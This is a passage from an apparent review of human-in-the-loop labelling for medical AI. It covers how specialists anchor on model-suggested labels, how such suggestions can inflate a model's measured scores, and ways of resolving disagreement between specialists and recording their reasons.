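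The bigger problem was that clinicians with pre-filled labels missed more of the concepts that the software had left unmarked. They found a median of 58% of these concepts, against 74% for clinicians without pre-filled labels. For compound terms, the figures were 31% and 64%. Only three people worked without pre-filled labels, so this comparison is weak by itself. Comparing each clinician with their own stage 1 results gives better evidence. On similar concepts, recall rose by an average of 4% among those who still had no pre-filled labels and fell by 12% among those who now had them.

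The clinicians did not notice the change. In the exit survey, all those with pre-filled labels said the labels made the remaining concepts easier to tag. One clinician who reported double-checking for unmarked passages had dropped from 63% to 37%.

Total recall was still slightly higher with pre-filled labels, so a hospital that only wants a list of diagnoses from its notes might reasonably use them. They are less suitable for a labelling loop, because the next version of the software has most to learn from the concepts this version missed, and a reviewer who skips those concepts leaves them out of the training data.

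The time savings were small as well. With a correct pre-filled label, clinicians took a median of 5 seconds instead of 7. With a wrong one, they took about 5 seconds longer than if they had started from nothing. If p is the share of pre-filled labels that are right, the average saving in seconds is roughly

2p − 5(1 − p)

Showing the suggested label saves time only when p, the share of suggestions that are right, exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. About 81% were right, so the estimated saving is about two-thirds of a second per suggestion. This figure is approximate because it mixes medians with averages.

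### Scoring a model on labels it influenced

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, studied a more subjective task with 410 crowdworkers, who were not specialists. The main test used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about Covid-19, vaccines and community support. Five people read each excerpt and chose from 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw the themes that GPT-4 had assigned. The first saw them as a line of "suggested tags", the second saw the same line with a note that the tags came from AI, and the third saw them as answers already highlighted on the form.

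Workers took longer with the suggestions, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 without them, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. The assisted groups reported more confidence in their answers. Their majority labels included 81–87% of the themes GPT-4 had assigned, depending on the format, compared with 40% for workers without suggestions. Highlighted answers increased unanimity the most, with all five workers endorsing 38% of GPT-4's themes, compared with 8% without suggestions.

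Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against each set of human labels. They used F1, which combines precision P and recall R into one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The classifier in the invented hospital has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.90, which give an F1 of 0.78. The same GPT-4 model scored 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, was also unchanged, but its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions had influenced the labels.

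Suppose the radiologist in the hospital example reviews all 260 flagged scans and wrongly accepts 40 of the 80 false alarms, while the unflagged scans keep the label "no disease". The new reference labels contain 220 cases of disease, all of which the classifier flagged. Its measured precision is now 220 / 260, or 85%, and its measured recall is 100%, although the true values are still 69% and 90%.

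Some of the increase in GPT-4's score may have come from real corrections, if workers recognised themes they would otherwise have overlooked. The experiment cannot separate these corrections from anchoring because it had no outside standard for what each speaker meant. Agreement between the models doesn't show which occurred either. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's labels, higher than either model scored against people who labelled without seeing suggestions, so the two models probably shared an interpretation of the themes that the crowd did not.

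The suggestions could also have changed the conclusions of a study that used these labels. Workers who saw no suggestions found only four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data. Workers who saw suggestions found 19, which tied that theme for second place among the personal motivations.

### Whether specialists resist

Schroeder and colleagues called for similar tests on domain experts. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had already run a small one with four specialists in international policy, reported in *The LLM Effect*. Each specialist assigned topics to the paragraphs of two hour-long interviews about AI policy in India, one without suggestions and the other with GPT-4's suggested topics already marked.

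Average agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was 0.44 for the blind labels and 0.72 for the assisted ones. Agreement was higher with suggestions for all four specialists and all four interviews. The model's measured precision rose from 44% to 71%, much as in the crowdworker study. The specialists also worked more than twice as fast, at 225 words a minute instead of 96, excluding one person who was delayed by interruptions.

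Suggestions had also affected the list of topics. In an earlier stage, two specialists who saw the model's proposed topics agreed on a list of 12, mostly by merging and deleting proposals. The two who worked without seeing them produced 27. All four then settled on 20 topics, five of which were missing from the model's list. One of the five was "policing and surveillance", which the specialists firmly defended although it came up in few paragraphs. An anchored reviewer can therefore miss a whole category as well as mislabel a case.

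Choi and colleagues had no independent reference labels, so their results show that the specialists moved towards the model but not whether their labels got worse. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, could check that. They asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the participants repeated the task with a model's estimates on the screen. For estimates like these, researchers often measure the pull of a suggestion as the weight of advice:

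weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (suggestion − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees a suggestion of 40% and settles on 30% has given the suggestion a weight of 0.5. This can be sensible, because the average of two independent and equally reliable estimates is usually more accurate than either one.

In a statistical model of all 560 assisted estimates, the pathologists' own first estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the suggestions 0.44. The 0.44 probably overstates the suggestions' influence, because a pathologist who looked again without help would also tend to move towards the true percentage, and so towards any suggestion that was roughly right. However, poor suggestions still influenced the estimates, though less strongly.

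With the model's suggestions, the pathologists' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. However, in 67 cases a pathologist moved to the model's side of the 25% threshold, which decides whether a sample contains enough tumour for one kind of DNA test. These changes corrected 29 mistakes but turned 38 right answers into wrong ones.

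Practice and ordinary inconsistency, rather than the suggestions, may have caused some of those changes, because the assisted round always came second and used the same images, and no group repeated the task without help. There were 19 harmful switches both with and without time pressure, but time pressure increased reliance on the model, and the estimates in the harmful cases were further from the truth. More experienced pathologists relied on the model less. This is some evidence that experience protects against anchoring, but only two of the 28 had worked for under five years.

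In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior retina specialists first outlined signs of diabetic eye disease on 51 images. The average overlap between two specialists' outlines was only 0.16, on a scale where 1 means identical. When specialists corrected outlines drawn by a model, the overlap was 0.71, and they left over 90% of the model's lesions unchanged. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the assisted round covered only 16 of the images and two junior specialists replaced two of the senior ones.

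Three people who start from the same drawing and change little of it will agree whether or not the drawing is right. In the unassisted round, some of the tiny lesions that specialists had marked turned out to be dust on the camera lens. If the model's drawing had included such a speck and everyone had kept it, their agreement would have increased. Even without a suggestion from a model, the drawing tool influenced the results. Its default brush was 10 pixels wide, and many lesions came out at exactly that size.

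*Digital Registrar* is the counterexample. Two pathologists corrected a language model's draft of the structured data in cancer pathology reports, and later relabelled 196 of the cases without the draft. Of 93 agreement scores, 72 were the same with and without the draft. This may be because a pathology report often states the answer outright, so a reader can check the draft against the text, whereas the boundary of a faint lesion is much more a matter of judgement. The pathologists may also have remembered some of the cases when they relabelled them.

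*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) also lists three earlier studies of expert annotators, published between 2010 and 2019, that reported no measurable bias from pre-filled labels. But as Levy and colleagues point out, such studies generally used two to four annotators and looked at overall agreement. They rarely examined what annotators did when a suggestion was wrong, which is when anchoring causes errors.

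### Better labels or only closer agreement

Suggested labels improve the final labels if they lead the specialist to correct more mistakes than she introduces. Suppose a radiologist working alone labels 85% of scans correctly, and her mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Suppose also that when they disagree, she can't tell which label is right and adopts the classifier's 40% of the time.

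| Classifier's accuracy | Her agreement with it, before and after | Her accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% → 87% | 85% → 87% |
| 80% | 71% → 83% | 85% → 83% |

With the better classifier, she is wrong and it is right on 13.5% of scans, and the reverse is true on 8.5%. If she accepts its label in 40% of these cases, her accuracy rises by two percentage points. With the worse classifier, the shares are 12% and 17%, and accepting its label at the same rate lowers her accuracy by two points. Her agreement with the classifier rises either way, so you can't tell from it whether her accuracy has improved. A weaker classifier could still help her if she accepted its label mainly when it was right. To do that, reviewers need an independent way to check a suggestion, such as an earlier scan or a definition.

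Beck and colleagues found that suggested labels greatly improved the accuracy of students labelling German tweets about Covid-19 measures. Students without suggestions labelled 71% of the test tweets correctly, compared with 91% for those with suggestions from a fixed model and 83% for those whose model also learned from their own answers in the second round. However, the test tweets came from the same 200 that the researchers had used to train the fixed model, and its suggestions for them were 97% correct. A student who accepted every one would have beaten both groups' averages. On tweets held back from training, the model was right only 68% of the time. The experiment shows that novices benefit from very good suggestions, but gives little evidence of how ordinary ones affect their accuracy.

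An apparent gain in accuracy can simply reflect agreement with the model's suggestions. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 secondary-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, first on their own and then again after seeing the output of a classifier that was right 70% of the time. Judged against the labels in a public dataset, the students changed 184 wrong answers to right ones and 59 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the classifier's output.

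The classifier had learned from labels in the same dataset. When a radiologist and two trainee radiologists regraded the 50 X-rays, they graded 23 as borderline, meaning neither clearly healthy nor clearly arthritic. Those 23 accounted for 90 of the net gain of 125 answers. On the other 27, scored by the new grades, the advice helped 61 times and harmed 40 times. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from students adopting the dataset's convention for images the panel found borderline. However, the panel's grades are not clearly a better standard, because its members' kappa on the full grading scale was only 0.18 before discussion.

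*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports the most encouraging result. In that study, 16 trained research coordinators and one nurse read cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy, both with and without assistance, in random order. Assistance cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242 and raised accuracy and agreement. By contrast, *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* reports no significant time saving when two ophthalmologists labelled 36 retinal images. Suggestions probably save the most time when they replace a long search or a lot of reading, and the least when the reviewer still has to inspect the whole image.

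### Judging before seeing the suggestion

The simplest way to keep a model's suggested label from influencing a specialist is to hide it until she has chosen her own. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that works this way at Duolingo, the language-learning company. Annotators decide from a single sentence whether the speaker must be, for example, an adult, a parent or a vegetarian, so that the app's characters say things that suit them. The annotators see the model's output only after making their own decision. A senior expert then reviews selected disagreements and keeps the annotator's label unless there is clear evidence against it.

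Used in this order, the model caught labels that people had missed. One annotator had overlooked "vegetarian" for an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!". When Gao and colleagues compared the original routine labels with the revised ones, precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often only about 0.5. Annotators were usually right when they applied a label, but they often missed labels that they should have applied. The low recall overstates how often this happened, because the sample deliberately included about two disagreements for every agreement and the rules had changed in the meantime. Still, people checking thousands of sentences for nine attributes will miss some labels, and a model can usefully suggest additions afterwards.

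Levy and colleagues suggest a similar setup for clinical notes, in which one annotator works without pre-filled labels and a second adds missing concepts from the model's list. This arrangement should preserve the first annotator's initiative, but they did not test it.

In the knee X-ray experiment, the students' first answers were exactly as accurate as their answers in a separate session without the classifier, 60.4% by the dataset's labels. An answer recorded before the suggestion appears can therefore also serve as a blind label. If the software stores the first and final answers and the hospital has a trustworthy reference label, the hospital can count how often the suggestion helped and how often it did harm. When the screen shows the suggestion from the start, an accepted label doesn't show what the specialist would have said alone.

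Neither Gao and colleagues nor Baltay and colleagues compared this design with showing the suggestion immediately, so we don't know how much anchoring it prevents. The students still changed many right answers to wrong ones. A specialist who has committed to an answer might also defend a mistake she would otherwise have corrected.

Having specialists judge before they see the model's label also loses much of the time saving. In a small check for *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators labelling emotions in short texts took about 50% longer without the model's labels. Agreement was only slightly lower, so the researchers kept showing the labels, though they could not tell from agreement which set of labels was better. A faster compromise is to have the radiologist judge first on only a random share of scans, say one in ten. She would work at the usual speed on the rest, and the hospital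 would have a running estimate of how much the suggestions were changing her judgments.

### Confidence flags and planted errors

In stage 2 of the experiment by Levy and colleagues, confidence flags made no noticeable difference to how often five clinicians fixed wrong labels. The clinicians saw a star beside high-confidence labels, which were 90% correct, and an exclamation mark beside low-confidence ones, which were 70% correct. In the survey, they said they had largely ignored the flags, which should have directed their attention to the labels most likely to be wrong. Accepting a doubtful label still took one click. Leaving low-confidence labels blank might work better and would probably take no extra time, since 70% is just below the break-even rate of 71%.

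Numerical scores can be confusing too. Baltay and colleagues displayed certainty as |2p − 1|, where p is the model's probability of disease. On that scale, scan 412's score of 0.58 becomes 16%. A reader could easily think the classifier's answer is probably wrong, when 16% means that the case is close to the threshold. Baltay and colleagues did not test how the students understood the number.

Levy and colleagues also propose planting wrong suggestions among the real ones and alerting users who accept them. They did not test this either, but one group of five clinicians worked with extra errors and no alerts. The software had wrongly highlighted extra phrases, such as "sister", which is not a medical concept, and on average the clinicians kept a third of them. They accepted wrong labels at a median rate of 20%, similar to the other groups, so the extra errors did not make them more suspicious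 of the labels. If planting errors and alerting users does make reviewers more careful, the alerts are probably the reason.

The hospital can also use planted errors to measure how well the radiologist is checking. Suppose it plants 20 false alarms in her queue and she catches 15. If she is equally good at spotting real ones, about 20 of the classifier's 80 false alarms will get past her. With so few tests, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will be too high. The hospital must also remove the planted errors before retraining the classifier. False alarms test only whether she rejects bad suggestions. To find out whether she still looks for disease herself, the hospital would have to hide some correct suggestions and count how many of those cases she found.

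## Resolving disagreement between specialists

Most labelling loops need one reference label for each case, so a hospital needs a rule for resolving disagreements between its radiologists. For scan 412, the rule was to ask a senior colleague. Another rule could have produced a different label from the same opinions.

### Voting, arbitration and discussion

Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning*, describe three common procedures:

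- In a majority vote, three or more specialists label the case separately and the most common label wins.
- With a senior arbiter, two or more specialists label the case separately, and a more experienced colleague decides if they disagree.
- In discussion to consensus, three or more specialists label the case separately and then talk through any disagreement until they all accept one label.

Suppose radiologists A and B think a shadow on a lung is a scar, while radiologist C thinks it is a tumour. A majority vote makes the label "scar". If the hospital uses an arbiter, only A and C read the scan, and a senior radiologist settles their disagreement. The senior radiologist sees in the notes that the patient had a fever and chooses "infection". If all three discuss the scan instead, C points out fine lines spreading from the edge of the shadow, which A and B had overlooked. They change their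 minds, and the label becomes "tumour". A biopsy might show which label is right, but none of the three procedures includes one.

The outcome also depends on which specialists read the scan first. If A and B had, they would have agreed on "scar" and the arbiter would never have seen it. A discussion starts only when somebody disagrees, so all three procedures miss a mistake that every reader makes.

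Arbitration takes the least work of the three methods. If two radiologists disagree on 10 of 100 scans, arbitration takes 210 readings, while a vote among three takes 300. Discussion takes the same 300 readings plus the time spent on each dispute.

### What discussion changed in eye photographs

Krause and colleagues compared voting with discussion on photographs of the retina. Diabetes can damage the retina's blood vessels, and doctors grade the damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 usable photographs. They then discussed every photograph they had disagreed on, partly online and partly in live sessions, until they reached consensus.

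The final consensus was that 210 photographs showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, the specialists had found 74%, 75% and 82% of these cases. Their majority vote found 88%, and the remaining 25 cases were identified only in discussion. The vote did better than any one specialist because the specialists tended to miss different cases. If their misses had been independent, a majority vote would have found about 87%.

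Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. A specialist who had noticed something the other two missed could persuade them, whereas a vote would have overruled that specialist.

These percentages compare the specialists' earlier judgements with the consensus they later reached. No independent evidence, such as another kind of scan or the patient's later eyesight, showed that the consensus was right.

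The causes of error give some reason to trust the consensus. Three ophthalmologists who had not taken part in the discussions graded the same photographs, and their majority vote differed from the consensus on 193 of them. A retina specialist then reviewed each difference and recorded its likely cause.

| Likely cause | Photographs | Consensus grade higher | Consensus grade lower |
|---|---|---|---|
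| Missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 | 63 | 6 |
| Artefact, such as dust, confused with disease | 39 | 6 | 33 |
| Microaneurysm confused with haemorrhage | 30 | 16 | 14 |
| Extent of the damage | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Haemorrhage or not | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Other | 10 | 5 | 5 |

More than half of the differences involved a missed microaneurysm or an artefact. Colleagues can often settle these by pointing at the photograph. Dust on a lens leaves the same mark on many photographs, so a panel that recognises it once can correct it elsewhere. Specialists mistook microaneurysms for haemorrhages and haemorrhages for microaneurysms almost equally often. When nothing else is wrong, the distinction between the two decides whether the grade is mild or moderate.

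### Tuning a model with 3,737 adjudicated images

Krause and colleagues trained their model on about 1.6 million photographs with ordinary grades from a screening programme's graders and from ophthalmologists. Discussing that many photographs would have been far too expensive, so they adjudicated only 3,737 other photographs, equal to 0.22% of the training set.

Engineers used the adjudicated photographs to tune the model, not to train it directly. Tuning means choosing between versions of the model with, for example, different image resolutions, learning rates or network designs. Adjudicated labels help here because voted labels can hide an improvement. If a new version detects ten microaneurysms that the voters missed, those detections count as false alarms under the voted labels and the new version looks worse.

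Krause and colleagues saw this effect when they increased the image resolution. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution improved the AUC by only about 1% when they scored the model against majority votes, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when they scored it against the consensus labels.

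For moderate or worse disease, they compared three models:

| Model | AUC against majority vote | AUC against consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with higher resolution | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The rise from 0.942 to 0.986 cannot be credited to adjudication alone, because the final model also had more training images, a newer network design and a finer set of grades to predict, and it combined the predictions of ten networks. Krause and colleagues did not tune the same model on voted labels for comparison, so the size of adjudication's contribution is unknown. They also left open whether adjudicated labels would help more in the training set itself.

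### Discussion without a meeting

Specialists can discuss a case without meeting. *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* describes panels of three radiologists who worked remotely and at different times. In each round, they took turns in random order, labelling the image and leaving comments, which the others could read. The software hid their identities, so nobody could defer to a colleague because of seniority. They could still anchor on one another's labels, as reviewers do on a classifier's suggestion.

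Most panels stopped after two rounds, or sooner if they agreed, while one had up to three more. A majority vote settled any remaining disagreements. Some final labels may therefore come from a vote, and the feedback loop should record which ones because they are less certain than labels reached by consensus.

*Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Schaekermann et al., 2019) compared remote panels of retina specialists with a panel that met in person. The remote panels' grades agreed closely with the in-person panel's (kappa 0.92 to 0.96). This is better evidence than agreement within one panel, because the panels reached similar grades without influencing each other.

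However, their kappa was weighted to penalise large differences in grade much more than small ones. Krause and colleagues used the same measure and got 0.91 between the majority vote and the consensus, although the vote had missed 12% of the moderate or worse cases. Two sets of grades can therefore have a weighted kappa above 0.9 and still differ in ways that matter to patients.

Schaekermann and colleagues also found that panels needed fewer rounds when they used a rubric based on features, the individual signs of disease. If one specialist says "moderate" and another says "severe", neither can tell from the grades alone where they differ. If both list the signs they see, they may find that one counted a spot as a haemorrhage and the other took it for dust.

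In the ECHoES trial, reported in *Effectiveness of Community versus Hospital Eye Service follow-up*, three experts had to decide whether an eye disease had become active again in 288 written cases with images. They first agreed on a table that converted features into an answer. For example, fluid under the retina always meant that the disease had reactivated. After that, they could disagree only about whether a feature was present. They still needed a meeting for 69 of the 288 cases (24%), so a clear rule may do more to narrow disputes than to prevent them.

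### Which disagreements discussion can settle

*Evaluating medical AI systems in dermatology under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) separates uncertainty in the labelling process from uncertainty in the case itself. More reviewers or better training can reduce the first kind. If a photograph does not contain enough information for a diagnosis, even a long and expensive discussion will generally not help.

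For a labelling loop, it is useful to distinguish four causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Example | What can settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A reader overlooks a microaneurysm | Discussion, if a colleague noticed it |
| Missing information | One scan cannot show whether a shadow has grown | An earlier scan or another test |
| Vague definition | Readers measure "close to the centre" differently | Discussion, if the panel agrees on a rule |
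| Difference of judgement | Readers see the same haemorrhages but disagree on severity | Discussion may bring agreement, but cannot prove who was right |

Other reviewers can follow a panel's agreement only if it becomes a written rule. In the study by Krause and colleagues, specialists used different definitions. Some referred patients for swelling near the centre of the retina if fatty deposits lay within two optic disc widths of the centre (the optic disc is the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye). The standard protocol for that set of photographs set the limit at one width. The panel noticed the difference and reassessed the affected photographs, but the 3,737 tuning photographs kept the two-width rule.

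A difference of judgement is harder to recognise because it can look like other kinds of disagreement until the panel has ruled them out. When two radiologists have the same scans, notice the same features and use the same definition but still disagree, further discussion may only show which of them is more persuasive.

In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a way to choose the remedy for each case. Crowd workers rated how similar two words were or how toxic an online comment was, and the software measured how uncertain each worker was and how much they disagreed with each other. The researchers added context when individual workers were uncertain, and had a group discuss the item and write guidelines when workers were confident but disagreed.

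On the two tasks, context reduced individual uncertainty by 21% and 26% in the most uncertain tenth of items. Guidelines from discussion reduced disagreement by 22% and 11% in the most disputed tenth. However, adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2–4%. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the item reduced both uncertainty and disagreement among the most uncertain items, but the improvement was not statistically significant when items that needed no remedy were included.

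These were crowd workers doing fairly subjective tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence about radiologists, though the principle is still easy to apply. Two radiologists who are sure but disagree about a shadow should discuss it, but if both are unsure, the hospital should look for an earlier scan before it calls a meeting.

### Keeping the spread of opinions

Some researchers argue that the feedback loop should preserve disagreement between specialists instead of settling it. In this approach, called perspectivism, the reference label can be a distribution of opinions, such as two-thirds "scar" and one-third "tumour". A single label would make this case look the same as a unanimous one.

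Stutz and colleagues give an example in which six dermatologists examined photographs of the same skin growth. Each listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, sometimes with ties.

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Haemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical naevus | – |
| 3 | Haemangioma | Melanoma, melanocytic naevus or bruising | – |
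| 4 | Haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | Melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | Haemangioma | Melanoma | Melanocytic naevus |

The usual scoring rule for this dataset gives a first choice a weight of 1, a second choice 1/2 and a third choice 1/3. Tied diagnoses share the weight equally. The two leading diagnoses therefore score:

haemangioma = 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.83

melanoma = 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.33

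The reference label becomes "haemangioma", a growth of blood vessels that the dataset classes as medium risk, because it has 33% of the total weight, against 27% for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Yet five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and four listed haemangioma. Without dermatologist 3, melanoma would have had more weight, 2.17 to 1.83.

The single label also affects how a classifier scores. Stutz and colleagues compared two classifiers that each suggested three diagnoses for this growth. Both included haemangioma, so the usual method would count both as correct, but only one included melanoma. They then used a statistical model to draw many plausible sets of probabilities from the six opinions. The classifier that included melanoma listed the most probable diagnosis in every draw, while the other did so in 70% of them.

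Across the whole test set, the usual method overestimated performance by up to several percentage points. The corrected scores depend on the choice of statistical model and on how far the user decides to trust the dermatologists. For example, the classifier without melanoma scored 70% under one model and 52% under another.

Single labels can also make a classifier's stated uncertainty too small. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) studied classifiers that return a set of possible diagnoses, built to contain the right one with a chosen frequency. When the researchers set that frequency at 72% using voted labels, the sets fell short of it by an average of 10% in covering the experts' actual opinions.

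*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when reference labels are very uncertain, a human expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. Suppose qualified specialists are evenly split between two labels on a group of cases, and the reference label is the opinion of one of them. Another specialist will match it about half the time, as will a coin toss. If specialists favour one label by nine to one, a specialist who gives that label will match the reference 90% of the time, while a coin toss will still match it only 50% of the time.

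The main reply to perspectivism is that acting on a label requires a single answer. A patient either has a biopsy or does not, and an advertisement either stays up or comes down. Chen and Zhang accept that recording uncertainty is useful, but say that decision-makers must often reduce it.

The reply is right about the action, but choosing one action does not require settling on one diagnosis. A doctor who knew that five of six dermatologists had considered melanoma would probably order a biopsy, even though the final label was "haemangioma". The 27% is a share of weighted opinions, not the patient's chance of having cancer, but it is still a better warning than a label that omits melanoma. With an advertising policy, there may be no further test to order, in which case someone with the authority to interpret the policy has to choose.

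A more serious problem for perspectivism is that some minority opinions are mistakes. At least 38% of the differences in the table from Krause and colleagues came from signs of disease that the ophthalmologists had missed. Keeping those answers as legitimate views would train a classifier to be less confident in detecting real disease. It makes more sense to correct mistakes through discussion first and then keep any remaining disagreement. As with suggested labels, the hospital should also store the first answers, to check whether the discussion removed mistakes or reasonable doubts.

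### What the label leaves out

Even a label that everyone accepts records only the conclusion. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) call this "know-what" and contrast it with "know-how", the practices experts use to reach a conclusion they can act on.

In scan 412, the senior radiologist decided that the shadow was a scar because it had not changed in two years. The label "no disease" does not record this reason. If the classifier sees only the new scan, retraining teaches it that shadows that look like this are harmless. It could then dismiss an identical shadow that appeared within the past year.

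Lebovitz and colleagues spent 11 months in 2019 observing the radiology department of a large American hospital. They watched managers, most of whom were also working radiologists, assess five AI tools. The developers had reported strong results, including an AUC of 0.989 for a tool that estimates a child's bone age from a hand X-ray. When the hospital tried the tools on its own cases, all five performed worse than expected.

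The managers examined the labels for explanations. They learned that the human readers for a mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier images. The developers had wanted people and software to work from the same information, but in ordinary practice a radiologist who ignored earlier images would be committing malpractice. Elsewhere, the paper lists biopsy results as this tool's reference labels, so withholding the earlier images may have affected the comparison with radiologists more than the training.

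In another case, the managers discussed a patient as they would in their daily work, considering the details of the condition and the conflicting evidence. They concluded that several diagnoses were equally likely and that recording any of them as the truth would be unacceptable.

The trials do not prove that missing know-how caused the poor results. The hospital compared most of the tools with the opinions of one or two of its own specialists, so when they disagreed, the tool could have been wrong, the specialists could have been wrong, or they could have followed different standards. Software also often does worse on a new hospital's patients and equipment. The managers still took three of the five tools further. They thought their existing ways of measuring brain tumours and bone age were poor enough that an imperfect tool might help, and they could tolerate some errors from a tool that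 only moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue.

The argument applies most clearly where specialists use information that the classifier doesn't receive. An adjudication panel can preserve some of that information by recording its reasons, such as "unchanged since the earlier scan". Engineers could then give the classifier both scans, or have it defer when no earlier scan exists.

### Cases on which both specialists abstain

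Specialists sometimes agree that a case has no clear answer. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) built reference labels for 500 questions about 100 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors treat over many years. Two hundred questions asked for a single fact, such as whether the patient was taking a certain drug. Another 200 required evidence from several dates or documents, and the last 100 required a judgement based on several criteria, such as whether the patient was eligible for a treatment.

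Two of four oncologists answered each question from the patient's records, without seeing each other's answer or any model output. They could tick a box to abstain if the records did not clearly support an answer. They agreed directly on 326 questions.

A senior haematologist settled another 143 cases by reviewing both answers, the supporting documents and the comments side by side. When only one oncologist had abstained, the haematologist checked the other's answer before accepting it. In 56 cases, the two answers were equivalent but worded differently, and another 52 involved errors too small to affect treatment. Only 12 were disagreements that could have changed the patient's care. The rest were mainly ambiguous questions, answers with different amounts of detail and single abstentions.

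The adjudicated labels still contained mistakes. Moll and colleagues tested a language-model system on the questions, and the haematologist reviewed the 115 cases in which its answer differed from the reference. The system was right and the reference wrong in 11 of them, and both answers were defensible in another 39. Nobody reviewed the cases in which the two agreed, so there may be more errors. The haematologist had also drafted the questions and settled every dispute without a second arbiter to check the decisions.

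The study left out the remaining 31 questions. Both oncologists had abstained on 29, which the haematologist never reviewed, and the haematologist abstained on the other two. Of the 31, 21 were among the 200 questions about several dates or documents, 10 were among the 100 about criteria, and none were single-fact questions.

The system matched the reference on 79.6% of the remaining 469 questions. Its score on all 500 would have been 74.7% if it had matched the reference on none of the 31 missing questions, and 80.9% if it had matched on all of them. The change in the mix of easy and hard questions matters much less, since the score would have been 79.3% with the original mix and the same accuracy on each type of question.

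More importantly, excluding these cases removed the chance to see what the system does when the records do not support an answer. It is useful to know that two oncologists both abstained, because a system that answers the same question confidently could mislead a doctor. Moll and colleagues could have kept these cases with the label "cannot be determined", after the haematologist had checked that the oncologists had not missed a document.

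Leaving out cases can also make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 public cases that three dermatologists had labelled. In 318 of them, all three considered the images good enough to judge. The researchers then kept only the 78 for which they could reconstruct each dermatologist's list of diagnoses. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case than the 240 dropped at this step, and the dermatologists were less confident about them, so a model's score on the 78 may understate how well it would do on all 318.

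## Turning specialists' corrections into written rules

The senior radiologist corrected the label on scan 412 to "no disease" because the shadow had not changed in two years. That reason could also correct the label for any other patient with an older scan on file, but only if somebody writes it down in a form that a classifier can use.

Specialists used to pass on such reasons mainly by talking to engineers. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021) describes conversations and labelling exercises with legal, medical and financial professionals that lasted weeks or months. Even so, these exchanges usually produced nothing that an engineer could feed straight into a model.

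Labelling functions were one attempt to fix this. They are short programs that vote for a label or abstain. Snorkel, a system from Stanford University, made them popular in the late 2010s. One function might vote "no disease" whenever a radiologist's report contains "unchanged since". Many functions are unreliable, so Snorkel estimates each one's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others, then combines the votes into probable labels for training a classifier. A few functions can label thousands of cases, but someone has to code each one. The specialist also can't tell which rule led to a particular prediction by the trained classifier.

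### From a comment to a new prompt: CALICO

A language model can label cases by following a written prompt, so a specialist can change its labels by changing the text. Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CALICO*, describe a system for researchers who have a codebook and unlabelled data but may not know how to write prompts. It works as follows:

1. The expert uploads the codebook. Software extracts the labels, definitions and examples, flags gaps and inconsistencies, and lets the expert correct the result.
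2. The software writes a prompt for each question in the codebook, which the expert can read and edit.
3. A language model uses the prompts to draft labels.
4. The expert looks through the drafts and comments in ordinary language on repeated errors and borderline cases.
5. The system condenses the comments into general guidance, such as where the boundary between two labels lies. It stores the guidance with the version of the codebook it belongs to.
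6. The expert sees a proposed new prompt with the changes marked. It becomes the next version only if the expert approves it.

At the hospital, a radiologist might comment, "This has looked the same since 2022, so I'd call it a scar." The guidance might become, "Label a shadow 'no disease' if an earlier scan shows it at the same size." CALICO does not retrain the language model, so the comments affect later labels only through the prompt.

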